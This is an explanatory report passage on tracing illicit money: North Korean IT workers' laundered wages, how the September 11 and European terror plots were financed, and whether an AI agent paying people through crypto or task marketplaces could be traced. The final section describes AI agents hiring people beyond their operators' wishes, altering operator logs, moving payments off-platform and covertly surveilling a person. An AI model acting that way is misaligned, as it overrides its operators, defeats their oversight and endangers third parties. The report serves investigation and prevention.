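Her bank records could show money leaving the country, but a transfer to an individual overseas doesn't prove that the North Korean government received it.

### Following wages to Kim and Sim

In a separate case, investigators traced the money much further. On 5 June 2025 the Justice Department asked a court in Washington to give the government ownership of cryptocurrency and other digital assets worth more than $7.74 million. According to the department's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million Laundered*, North Korean workers earned the money at blockchain companies and elsewhere, often in the stablecoins USDC and USDT, and sent some of it home through two men.

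One was Kim Sang Man, the head of Chinyong, a North Korean defence ministry company that manages teams of workers in Russia and Laos. The other was Sim Hyon Sop, who represented the country's Foreign Trade Bank. *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $7.7 Million in Cryptocurrency*, in which the tracing-software vendor TRM Labs summarises the complaint, describes each link between the two men and the employers.

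| Link | What happened | Records that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer to workers | A US cryptocurrency company hired two developers, "Joshua Palmer" and "Bram Chen" | Their CVs and identity papers, and the company's payments through an exchange |
| Workers to collection addresses | Wages moved from the workers' own wallets to addresses that pooled them | The blockchain |
| Collection addresses to exchange accounts | The pooled money reached accounts under false names | The blockchain, and the Russian and Malaysian papers used to open the accounts |
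| Exchange accounts to Kim | Kim collected money in two accounts and passed it on | Forged Russian papers, and logins from Korean-language devices in Russia and the United Arab Emirates |
| Kim to Sim | Sim's wallet received more than $24 million between August 2021 and March 2023, most of it from Kim's accounts | The blockchain and exchange records |
| Sim to a trader | Much of the balance went to a trader in the Emirates who turned cryptocurrency into ordinary money | The blockchain |

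The exchanges had received forged identity documents, so the names in their customer files were wrong. The files still helped investigators, who traced more than 84 exchange accounts linked to the network and found that the same devices had logged in to several of them under different identities. If a laptop's user is listed as Russian on one exchange and Malaysian on another, at least one of those identities is probably invented. The blockchain shows how money moved between the accounts, and the login records show that the same people were using them.

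The workers tried to make the money harder to trace. They moved it in small amounts, much as Ames had done with his deposits, swapped it for other currencies, moved it between blockchains and mixed it with other funds. They also bought non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles that can hold value. Investigators still followed the money to Sim, but a forfeiture complaint covers only the money they found, so it would leave out any wages the workers hid successfully.

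The evidence for the last link, Sim's wallet, is thinner. He controlled the wallet himself, so no exchange had customer records for it. Neither the official announcement nor TRM Labs' summary explains how investigators established that it was his. TRM Labs places him in Dubai, but Willkie's *United States designates two individuals and one entity for laundering funds* (2024) describes him as based in China.

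Sim also needed brokers, because a government can't pay most equipment suppliers in stablecoins. Prosecutors had already charged him in April 2023 with conspiring to launder the workers' earnings. They also charged him with a second conspiracy, described in the Justice Department's *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Rep Charged*, to buy goods for North Korea with stolen cryptocurrency. In that scheme, traders allegedly found front companies in Hong Kong and arranged for the suppliers to receive US dollars. Those payments would have looked like ordinary commerce to a bank that couldn't see the cryptocurrency behind them.

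### What the workers earn and what the authorities find

The US Treasury says the schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. An older estimate quoted by SecurityWeek was $250 million to $600 million a year, from roughly 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea. If 4,000 people generated $800 million, they would have averaged $200,000 each. That is possible if many of them hold several jobs at once, as Chapman's figures suggest, but there may also be more workers than the older estimate included.

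The authorities have disrupted the schemes repeatedly since 2025:

- In June 2025 the Justice Department announced operations in 16 states, in which the authorities seized 29 financial accounts, 21 websites and about 200 computers.
- In November 2025 five men admitted helping the workers get jobs at American companies.
- In April 2026 a court sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to nine years and nearly eight years in prison. According to Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, they had run laptop farms for a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities, reached more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million.
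- In September 2026 FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and took about 187 laptops and other devices.

The department announced the Texas searches in October, along with an indictment in Ohio and the arrests of two Americans. It accuses the two of helping North Koreans earn about $3 million from some 70 companies between 2019 and 2025. Information Age's *Fake IT workers* puts the figure at more than $4 million. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reported that the department wouldn't say whether the arrests were related to the searches. Twelve other people face charges in the case, and the ten whom prosecutors have named are based in China.

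Chapman, the two Wangs and the Ohio defendants together account for about $25 million earned over several years, or around 3 per cent of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. Investigators have traced other wages, including those that reached Sim. In December 2024 American officials estimated that one group of workers had earned $88 million over six years, according to SecurityWeek. The published cases still cover only a small part of the total.

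The authorities recover even less. North Korean workers would earn the $7.74 million in the forfeiture complaint in about three and a half days at the rate the Treasury gives for 2024.

### Tracing money and stopping it

Investigators can trace a payment with records alone, but stopping it requires someone who controls the money, such as an exchange or a stablecoin issuer, and who is willing or obliged to act. Frozen money still belongs to its owner unless a court orders its forfeiture.

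In Sim's case, Tether froze some wallets when American investigators asked, and the authorities seized other assets under warrants in 2022 and 2023. The FBI described this as one of the first times it had taken money from North Korean IT workers before their government could use it. But the wallet had been receiving money since August 2021, and much of that money had gone to the trader in the Emirates. In December 2024, the Treasury sanctioned the network that converted money for Sim. The sanctions may have deterred others from dealing with the network, but they couldn't recover dollars that suppliers had already received.

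Sim himself was beyond the reach of law enforcement. In March 2026, almost three years after his indictment, the Treasury added more cryptocurrency addresses to his entry on its sanctions list, according to TRM Labs' *Beyond IT Worker Fraud*. Australia sanctioned him that October.

Thefts from exchanges show more clearly that investigators can trace money without being able to stop it, because everyone knows from the start that the money is stolen. On 21 February 2025 hackers took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. TRM Labs attributes the theft to the North Korean group Lazarus. Anyone can follow stolen funds like these on the blockchain as they move. TRM Labs says that North Korean hackers typically split the proceeds into smaller transactions, then send them to brokers or to exchanges with weak checks. They change some of the money into ordinary currency and leave the rest in wallets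 for long periods. A tracing company can watch these wallets for years without being able to take anything from them.

The theft of more than $6 billion from Binance in October 2026 gave the authorities a much better chance of recovering stolen money. The US Secret Service says it identified and froze some of the money within minutes. Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack* names five companies and projects that froze funds, including Tether and Circle. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the announcement reproduced by Texas Border Business. North Korea denies any part in the theft.

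In mid-November the hackers were still laundering the rest through mixers, exchanges and bridges, which transfer money between blockchains, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). The FBI had published an alert asking cryptocurrency firms to block transactions from the addresses involved, but the alert works only if the firms comply.

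| Case | Money involved | Money stopped or ordered forfeited | Approximate share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chapman's laptop farm | More than $17 million | $284,556, plus an order to pay $176,850 | Under 3 per cent |
| Sim's wallet | More than $24 million | No more than $7.74 million | A third at most |
| Binance theft | More than $6 billion | Over $2.9 billion | Just under half |

The share for Sim is a maximum because some of the $7.74 million came from other people's accounts. The Binance figure includes frozen money that no court has yet awarded.

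Speed probably explains much of the difference. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture claim less than four weeks after the theft from Binance. In Sim's case, more than two years passed between the indictment and the claim. An employer who receives competent work for a salary doesn't know that anything is wrong, so nobody asks to freeze the money when it is paid.

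Regular wages are vulnerable in one way that a theft is not, because the payments keep arriving. TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Front Companies Laundering Proceeds from Cybercrime* describes steady, salary-like payments into addresses linked to North Korea's Cheil Bank. The pattern alone is weak evidence, since honest freelancers also receive regular payments in stablecoins. But once investigators have connected an address with the bank, they can expect more money there and ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze it. Tether, one such issuer, had blocked 26 of the 53 addresses on the Treasury's list before the Treasury announced the sanctions. The addresses together held about $5.4 million.

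Investigators can also cut off future wages without recovering past ones. The notes on Chapman's laptops in effect listed companies that might still have been paying North Korean workers, and each company could stop paying by dismissing one employee.

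## Cheap attacks and the limits of watching money

Once investigators had linked an address to North Korea's workers, they could expect more wages to arrive there. They have much less to look for with terrorist attacks, because most cost little and the attackers spend the money on ordinary things such as rent, food and travel. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were unusually expensive, yet no American bank reported any of the hijackers' transactions beforehand.

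*Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, is probably the fullest public account of that money. They wrote it as staff of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government. The commissioners didn't formally approve the text, so its conclusions are the staff's own.

### How al-Qaeda paid for September 11

*The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, an appendix to the 9/11 Commission staff's study, estimates the total cost at $400,000 to $500,000. The 19 hijackers spent more than $270,000 in the United States, and another recruit, Zacarias Moussaoui, cost at least $50,000. The rest went on passports, visas, travel, the organisers' expenses and recruits who didn't take part. The staff had only fragmentary evidence for many of these items, but Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, gave a similar figure of about $400,000. These figures exclude the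 training camps in Afghanistan. The plot cost less than 2 per cent of al-Qaeda's annual budget of about $30 million.

About $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. Roughly $130,000 of it arrived by transfer from the United Arab Emirates and Germany, and the hijackers carried much of the rest into the country as cash or traveller's cheques. Some also used bank cards to draw on accounts abroad.

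Most of the transfers came from Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai and kept the plot's cash in a laundry bag at home. He sent $119,500 in six payments during 2000. The largest, $70,000, annoyed Mohammed, who thought it would alert the security services. Ali wasn't worried, because Dubai's computer companies often transferred amounts that large.

The hijackers opened accounts in their own names, using their passports. They made occasional large deposits and many small withdrawals, as foreign students often do. Two of them opened the group's first American account with $9,900, just below the threshold for a currency transaction report, but a single deposit of that size from a new arrival is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

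A bank came closest to noticing something wrong in June 2001, when a SunTrust branch in Florida refused to cash a cheque for $2,180 for one of the hijackers. His identity documents showed different addresses, and staff thought the signature didn't match. SunTrust told its other branches to watch the account for fraud, but it had no evidence of a crime to report. The Commission's staff concluded that, even with hindsight, no bank should have filed a suspicious activity report on any of the hijackers.

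Unexplained affluence wouldn't have exposed the hijackers either. The $300,000 is about $16,000 each, and the plot's leader, Mohamed Atta, was especially frugal. A bank also had no salary to compare with a student's spending, since he might be living on money from his parents.

### The failed search for a profile

*Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of the same 9/11 Commission staff study, explains why banks are better at spotting money launderers than terrorists. A drug dealer has to get large amounts of cash into the banking system, and a bank that knows its customer's business can see that the cash doesn't fit. A terrorist's transactions are usually small and consistent with what the bank knows about the customer. The government may have intelligence that would identify the customer as a terrorist, but the bank doesn't.

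After the attacks, the FBI looked for what the hijackers' finances had in common. They had gone to banks in groups, described themselves as students, received transfers from the Emirates, and spent heavily on flying lessons and air fares, particularly first-class ones. This profile might have helped catch a second group preparing exactly the same attack. The New York Clearing House, a consortium of large banks, then spent two years working with government investigators on a more general profile and concluded that they couldn't produce one.

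The staff also worried that, without a good profile, banks might fall back on religion or nationality, which would treat many innocent customers unfairly and find almost no terrorists. Banks have better software now than when the study was written in 2004, but software can only separate terrorists from other customers if their transactions differ, and the evidence from cheaper plots suggests that they often don't.

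### Plots that cost less than a used car

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers attacked London's transport system. *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018), from the Barcelona research institute IEMed, puts the cost at about $14,000. CBS News reported that two experts' estimates for London left out some suspects' travel to Pakistan, so cost comparisons between plots are rough. The House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006) found no evidence that the group had received outside money.

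One of the bombers did leave unexplained wealth. According to press reports, Shehzad Tanweer, who helped in his family's fish and chip shop, had £121,000 in a bank account when he died. Some people speculated that terrorists in Pakistan had paid him, but further inquiries reportedly convinced the police that they hadn't, and that a relative might have been evading tax. A bank that reported the account as odd would have been right, and would have flagged a dangerous customer, but the money was unrelated to the danger.

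*The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examined a much larger group of cases. It used court documents and press reports on 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. These were the best documented of 110 known cells, and generally the most serious.

| Estimated cost of the plot | Cells |
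|---|---:|
| Police intervened before the cell spent anything | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Three-quarters of the plots therefore cost less than $10,000. The figures are a little low, because Oftedal counted only what a cell had spent by the time the authorities stopped it. She also left out living expenses, which made up much of the hijackers' spending in America. Even so, many of these plots cost about as much as Russian recruiters offer for sabotage, which is a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

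The cells' income was equally ordinary. In 58 per cent of them, members used their own wages, benefits or savings. About a quarter received support from an international terrorist organisation, and only two cells had money from Islamic charities. The cell behind the failed car bombings in London in June 2007 included a hospital doctor, whose salary and savings paid for most of the attack's cost of about £7,000 to £8,000. Unlike a paid spy, the doctor could have explained all his income, and only the purpose of the spending was criminal.

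Nineteen of the 40 cells were entirely self-financed, and about ten of these (53 per cent) carried out an attack, against about four of the 19 cells with some outside support (21 per cent). Oftedal thinks part of the reason is that self-financed cells have no financial links to known terrorists. But they also tend to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks, which makes them harder to detect by other means. The numbers are small enough that a few cases could change the percentages considerably.

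Despite these figures, financial controls may have made large attacks harder to organise, while the remaining plots became harder to detect. All five cells before 2002 had outside support, whereas 61 per cent of those from 2008 to 2013 had none. Oftedal suggests that tighter controls after 2001 may have cut off some of the foreign money, though she notes that she found only a correlation. Nearly a third of the cells had trouble raising money, and none of the plots costing over $20,000 was entirely self-financed.

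The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, published its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* in July 2025. Oftedal had found no cell using cryptocurrency or mobile payments. According to *FATF Releases Major Update on Terrorist Financing Risks*, a summary by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, FATF now describes a mix of digital and conventional methods, including virtual assets, gaming platforms and cash couriers. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Report on Evolving Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) highlights FATF's warning about lone attackers, often young, who need only very small sums.

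FATF also found major or structural deficiencies in 69 per cent of the countries it reviewed. Correcting these might expose more transfers from terrorist organisations, but it would do little about the cheapest attacks in Oftedal's study, in which the weapon cost as little as £2.

### Ten million customers and 50 operatives

Suppose 50 of a bank's ten million customers are paid operatives, and the bank has a test that flags 80 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the test is far better than anything the New York banks could devise.

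Suppose investigators apply the same test to 200 people who had access to a leaked secret, and exactly one of them is the spy. The list that included Ames was about that long, with 198 employees.

| | All customers | People with access |
|---|---:|---:|
| People tested | 10,000,000 | 200 |
| Operatives or spies among them | 50 | 1 |
| Correctly flagged, on average | 40 | 0.8 |
| Wrongly flagged, on average | About 10,000 | 0.2 |
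| False positives for each true one | 250 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a flagged person is guilty | 0.4 per cent | 80 per cent |

The test flags 80 per cent of operatives and 0.1 per cent of innocent people, so it is 800 times as likely to flag an operative. But innocent customers outnumber operatives by about 200,000 to one, so nearly everyone flagged is innocent. On the access list, innocent people outnumber the spy by only 199 to one, so a flagged person is four times as likely to be guilty as innocent.

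The bank's test would have to wrongly flag only one customer in 250,000 to produce one false positive for each operative it found. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of customers, it would produce 2,500 false positives for each operative. The same rate on the access list would produce about two innocent suspects, and investigators could check both by hand.

The second calculation assumes the spy is on the list. If not, everyone the test flags is innocent. The joint unit's list, for example, left out Hanssen. Even when the list includes the spy, the test misses the spy one time in five, so a search that flags nobody doesn't clear the people on the list.

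Even with a ratio of 250 to one, it would be feasible to review every flagged customer. At two hours each, 11 analysts could get through all 10,040 in about a year, and a government would gladly pay for that if it led to 40 operatives. But the analysts would be looking at the same unremarkable transactions as the software. To separate the 40 from the others, they would need information from outside the bank, such as an intercepted message or a name from an informant. American firms already file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, so adding 10,000 weak ones could also make the better ones harder to find.

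### Two names in August 2001

Financial tracking can still help when banks don't find the terrorist themselves. Once investigators have a name, bank records can show where that person lives, what he is buying and who his associates are. Roth and colleagues thought it essentially impossible to cut off al-Qaeda's money completely, but considered financial tracking a very effective way to find its members and disrupt plots.

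By August 2001 the US government had reason to believe that two al-Qaeda operatives in the September 11 plot, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until 10 September. They paid for hotel rooms by debit card, which could have led the FBI to them.

The same records pointed to the other three men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77:

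| Hijacker | Link to Nawaf al-Hazmi in the bank records |
|---|---|
| Salem al-Hazmi, his brother | Nawaf bought tickets for both of them by debit card on 27 August |
| Hani Hanjour, the pilot | They opened savings accounts at the same bank, at the same time and with the same address |
| Majed Moqed | They opened accounts at another bank on 9 July, also with the same address |

None of these links would have meant much to a bank, since it is normal for brothers to travel together and for flatmates to share an address. The links mattered only if one of the people was already a suspected terrorist. Investigators might have gone on to find the other 14 hijackers. A CIA analysis published by The Black Vault, a website that collects released government documents, found that three hijackers generally received the money from abroad and distributed it to the others, so tracing one of those three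 could have exposed several more.

Searching bank records would probably not have found al-Mihdhar in time in 2001. The 9/11 Commission's staff noted that the FBI didn't know which of the country's thousands of financial institutions to ask. An agent would probably have started with the large banks, and subpoenas normally took a long time to produce results. The FBI official who founded its terrorist financing section said that his colleagues would find al-Mihdhar "in a heartbeat" under the system built after the attacks. He was describing his own creation, but he also admitted that the chance of finding al-Mihdhar in time in 2001 was extremely low.

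Congress dealt with part of the problem in Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, which lets the Treasury require thousands of institutions to check whether they have dealt with a named person. In one terrorism investigation, agents found two accounts by conventional means, and a Section 314(a) request then turned up 19 more.

Speed still matters, because institutions normally have two weeks to answer a request. If the FBI had sent one on 27 August, when al-Hazmi bought the tickets, a bank that took the full two weeks would have replied on 10 September. Agents would then have needed a subpoena to see the transactions. In an emergency the Treasury can ask for answers in as little as two days, so the search would probably have succeeded only if somebody had recognised the urgency.

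Searching by name can also produce false positives. One large financial institution told the staff that New York City alone had 85 people called Mohamed Atta. Investigators also need a date of birth or passport number, and the bank must have recorded it correctly. Asking thousands of institutions increases the risk of a leak. In 2003 the *New York Post* learned of a request in a terrorism case and telephoned the subjects to ask why the FBI was interested in them.

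The evidence that tracking has prevented attacks is harder to judge. The staff wrote that it had done so several times in a foreign country, but gave no details. In the one search they described more fully, the FBI quickly obtained useful records on people it suspected of entering the United States to commit terrorism, who turned out not to be terrorists. Such a result is still useful because it can spare innocent people a longer investigation. Oftedal cites a US Treasury claim that its programme for tracking international bank transfers helped to prevent or investigate several European plots. These include the Madrid and London bombings, where any help must have come too late to stop the attacks.

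### What the records showed afterwards

Financial records were most clearly useful in reconstructing the plot. For his first transfer, in April 2000, Ali used an exchange office in Dubai that copied his work identity card and noted his mobile number. He sent the other five payments through a different business that didn't ask for identification, mostly under aliases, but he still gave enough personal information for the FBI to connect them with him after the attacks. The Emirates helped by supplying the paperwork and letting agents interview witnesses.

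The records could also mislead. In September 2000, al-Hazmi deposited $1,900 in traveller's cheques that an acquaintance had bought in Saudi Arabia, and withdrew $1,900 in cash the same day. The 9/11 Commission's staff thought he had probably just cashed the cheques for the acquaintance, who didn't yet have an American bank account, though the deposit alone looks like a contribution to the plot.

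Investigators also could not trace the money to its original source. They followed most of it back to Mohammed, who had sent much of Ali's share by courier, and perhaps to one of al-Qaeda's financial managers. The staff thought this made little practical difference, because al-Qaeda could have paid for the attacks from another source if that one had run out.

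## Would an AI paying people be easier to trace?

Bank records could have led the FBI to the September 11 hijackers only after someone supplied a name. An AI that pays people has no passport, salary or home address, and the people it pays may not know they are working for software. But it would have to get money from somewhere and send it to a person, probably through companies that keep records. Investigators would therefore have a good chance of finding the people it paid, and a smaller chance of finding the person or company that ran it. They might never prove that an AI decided to make the payment. Much of this is inference, because AI systems have only recently begun to pay people, and researchers have studied the job advertisements more than the payments.

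### How software agents pay

A software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Since 2025, payment firms have built systems that let agents buy things for their operators, the people or companies that run them.

The most widely used of the new systems is x402. An agent requests data from a website, and the site replies with a price. The agent authorises a stablecoin payment, an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the fee, and the site releases the data. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* found that 99.6 per cent of the value moved in USDC, which its issuer can freeze.

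Agents can also pay by card. Stripe's *Monetize your Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* describes an experimental way for a business to charge an agent by card or stablecoin and receive the money in its ordinary Stripe account. According to the software company OpenZeppelin (2026), the major card networks have launched their own systems for agents. In April 2026, Google gave its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body.

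Nobody knows how much AI agents really spend. OpenZeppelin reported $24 million in x402 payments over 30 days in mid-2026. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counted only about $15 million since x402's launch in May 2025, after adjusting the figures. Forkast put the real volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day, or about $1 million a month, and quoted an analyst's estimate that half of all x402 transactions are artificial. In some of these, a single wallet is both buyer and seller.

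Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that faking x402 activity costs almost nothing because the facilitator pays the fees. They also point out that the blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment. An investigator looking at an x402 transfer therefore can't tell whether an agent, a person or a simple program sent it.

### Marketplaces where agents hire people

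Agents mostly use x402 to buy data and computing, at an average of about 14 cents per transaction, based on Visa's figures. To hire a person, an agent can use a marketplace such as RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. The agent searches workers' profiles or advertises a task, chooses somebody and puts the payment into escrow, where the platform holds it until the work is done. The worker sends proof, often a photograph with a time or location attached, and the agent approves it and releases the money.

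Accounts of the payment methods differ, perhaps because the methods have changed. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* says that the hiring side can pay by card or in USDC. Becher says workers can receive cryptocurrency, a Stripe payment or platform credits. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the payment page used ordinary cards and bank transfers. The method matters to investigators because a card, unlike a crypto wallet, normally has a named holder.

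RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles in late 2026, but there is much less work than that suggests. By March, workers had completed about 5,500 jobs, fewer than one for every hundred people registered. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) counted only 303 publicly visible listings on 20 February, offering a median of $25 per worker. The number of tasks shown on the home page at the time, 12,049, equaled the number of places for workers in those 303 listings.

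RentAHuman's rivals were almost empty. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched three marketplaces on 31 May and found 981 listings, of which 980 were on RentAHuman, one was on Human Pages and none were on GoHireHumans. When he checked GoHireHumans again in August, it had only four.

Identity checks on workers range from strict to almost none:

- RentAHuman offered verified accounts for $9.99 a month, according to Becher, but anyone could sign up as a worker.
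- Gigclaw's *Legal & Policies* (2026) requires government identification and tax numbers for payouts.
- KlawWorker has three levels of verification, the lowest of which needs only an email address. The agent can set the minimum level for each job.
- *Human Pages* checks cryptocurrency payments on the blockchain, but relies on the worker to confirm any other payment.

Glama, a directory of tools for AI systems, also lists a service through which agents can hire Russian-speaking workers and pay them in USDT. It is unclear how much business Gigclaw, KlawWorker or this service does.

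### Two suspicious listings

Mehta and Deshkumar found two accounts whose listings might have come from agents acting beyond their operators' wishes. One, "Cursor Agent", was apparently a programmer's AI assistant and advertised seven software and design tasks, possibly without the programmer's knowledge. The other, "Clawdia", wanted someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.

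Neither is a confirmed case of an AI paying somebody without its operator's approval. The researchers couldn't rule out that a person was directing both accounts, and a listing doesn't show that anyone received money. YeckehZaare's larger survey doesn't confirm such a case either, because it also covers listings rather than payments.

### The four stages without a human payer

An AI paying people would be easier to trace if it were acting without its operator's approval than if it were working for an intelligence service. An operator that hadn't approved the payments would be a victim, with good reason to hand over its records. An intelligence service would be the sponsor, and its files would be about as hard to reach as the KGB's were.

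An AI could get money by using a card or wallet its operator gave it, earning cryptocurrency through online work, or stealing cryptocurrency. The operator's accounts would show any missing money, and tracing companies may already have labelled the stolen cryptocurrency. Earned money would be harder to notice because nobody would miss it.

The AI would then have to keep the money somewhere. As a JURIST contributor observes, an AI agent has no legal identity, so it couldn't open a bank account in its own name. But it could control the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, which doesn't require a legal identity.

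An AI can't carry banknotes itself and has no diplomatic pouch, the sealed bag an embassy can send across borders without inspection. It would have to pay electronically or hire a courier, who would be another witness. The recipient would then need to turn the payment into something useful, and would have the same choices for doing so as any other paid source.

| Stage | Cash from an embassy | Stablecoins from a broker's wallet | Payment through a task platform |
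|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the money | Records stay in the sponsor's files | The broker may remember who bought the coins | A card or wallet funds the escrow |
| Holding it before payment | An officer keeps it in the embassy | It sits at a public address without a name | The platform has an account record |
| Sending it | Someone may see a meeting or a dead drop | The blockchain shows the time, amount and addresses | The platform can link the payment to a task and a worker |
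| Cashing out | The recipient spends or deposits notes | An exchange or cash desk may know the recipient | A payment firm may know the recipient, unless the payout goes to a wallet |
| What an AI would need | A person to handle the notes | Control of a wallet, or a broker willing to deal with it | An account on the platform and a way to fund it |

The table suggests that an AI would leave the most evidence if it used a task platform, and the weakest evidence if it and the worker both used their own wallets. No published case tests this comparison.

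### Why an AI might be easier to trace

Suppose an AI paid 40 people $25 each from one blockchain address. Police who found one worker could look up the payments to the other 39, even years later, as with the broker's wallet that paid three saboteurs. This would be harder if the AI used a busy broker or a new address for each payment.

A platform's records may link payments that can't be linked on the blockchain. One RentAHuman account posted 20 listings under three names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", but Mehta and Deshkumar could group them because the platform had given the account a fixed identifier. Some listings from other accounts also gave web addresses where workers had to send their results, and those addresses might lead investigators to the payer's computer. In the Schultz case, prosecutors needed private messages to show what each payment was for, whereas a platform normally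 stores the task with the price.

These records are less useful if the payer moves communication or payment off the platform. Eighteen of the 303 listings directed one or the other to outside services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The platform may also have too few staff to notice a problem itself. Y Combinator, which backs the company, lists a team of three on its page *RentAHuman*.

The best evidence would probably come from the AI's operator. If the operator keeps full logs, they could show the instructions the AI received, the steps it took, when it paid and some evidence of why, which is more than a bank record can show. But someone has to suspect a problem before reading the logs, and an AI with wide access to its operator's computers might be able to alter them. An intelligence service running its own AI has no reason to share its logs.

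Investigators can also expect many recipients to have passed an identity check at a bank or exchange. These checks are less useful when people lend or sell their accounts, as North Korea's helpers did. One RentAHuman listing offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and attracted 35 applications. An AI could presumably buy accounts in the same way, but each seller would be another witness, and login records could again identify the real user.

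### Why it might be harder

A $25 payment is too small to fund spending that colleagues would notice, such as a new car, and far too small to show up under the net worth method or trigger a suspicious activity report. Paying forty people $25 each would cost $1,000, about what each of the three saboteurs received, but no single recipient would get enough to attract attention.

This removes a possible lead but weakens the proof much less, because an electronic payment of $25 leaves as exact a record as one of $25,000.

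Sometimes there may be no payment to trace. One of the two researchers applied for a RentAHuman task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. If an AI got work done this way, investigators would have only the listing and messages as evidence.

Workers may not know what they are helping with. In a hypothetical published by JURIST, an AI tries to learn someone's daily routine. It asks one worker to report when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house at night. Each task looks harmless, and no worker could tell the police what the information was for.

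A worker who thinks the job is honest has no reason to delete messages, use a false name or refuse to talk. That could make these workers better witnesses than a paid spy, even if each can describe only one errand. It would be harder to notice that the errands are connected. A platform could see the connection if one account posted them all, but probably not if they came from several accounts on different platforms.

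Ordinary automated payments could also help hide an AI's payments to people. CryptoSlate's *Staggering $28 trillion flows through crypto’s ‘agent economy’* reports an estimate that automated and agent activity accounts for 19 per cent of blockchain transactions. Most of that activity isn't AI agents buying things. GOAT Network (2026), which sells blockchain services, puts agents' payments at about a millionth of the value of all stablecoin transfers.

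For now, a $25 payment to a person would stand out among x402 payments because it is about 180 times the average. An AI could avoid this by making a normal stablecoin transfer, which would look like the many that people make. Growth in agent payments would make unknown recruits harder to find, but base rates already make searching for them impractical. That growth would matter much less to investigators who start with a suspect.

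The trail may also end at a wallet whose keys only the AI controls. Even then, somebody may have supplied the wallet's first coins, and the AI needs computers to run on. If payment for a server came from the same wallet, the hosting company might have the operator's contact details or login records. Shared payments for servers and domains helped investigators link different parts of the GRU's hacking operation in the same way.

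### The recruit, the payer and the machine

Finding the recruit is the easiest of three separate problems. Police might need only a platform's account records or an exchange's customer file. To find the payer, they have to identify whoever funded the wallet or held the card, and they may have to trace the money through brokers or borrowed accounts.

Recognising that the payer is an AI is harder still. In February, RentAHuman's own data labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a "human", including all 99 that had arrived through software connections rather than the ordinary website. By the end of May, 72 of the 779 genuine tasks in YeckehZaare's survey carried a label linking them to an agent or bot. Nobody had verified the labels, and the 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names.

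People can also make the opposite mistake and believe an AI is hiring them when people are behind the offer. ITC.ua's *Журналіст два дні працював на ШІ з платформи RentAHuman*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Wired* reporter's experience, describes an agent called "Adi" offering him $110 to take flowers to the AI company Anthropic as thanks for creating its chatbot. The note with the flowers advertised a start-up, and the reporter concluded from the messages that the job was a marketing scheme rather than a gesture of thanks from an AI.

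An account's behaviour provides some evidence. The account with three names posted its 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is too fast for most people to write them by hand, but a person could write them in advance and post them with a simple program. YeckehZaare found that requests for photographs were more common in tasks labelled as coming from agents or bots (57 per cent) than in tasks with a human label (35 per cent), but he treats such differences as ideas to test. Neither pattern could show that an AI had chosen the task or decided to pay for it.

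That distinction affects what the authorities should do next. If a person is using an AI as a tool, arresting that person may stop the payments. If the AI is acting without approval, the operator has to shut it down, check whether other copies are doing the same thing and cut off their access to money. The distinction also affects who is guilty, because criminal liability usually depends on what someone intended or knew, as JURIST's contributor notes, and an operator may not have foreseen an instruction its AI produced.

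### Labels, identifiers and limits on spending

Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to disclose whether an AI agent is hiring. They also suggest that once people have applied for a task, the payer should have to pay or formally reject them before closing it. Disclosure would help workers decide what to accept, and might lead more of them to report odd requests. But a platform can verify only how a listing was submitted, and an AI can use the ordinary website through a browser, as a person would.

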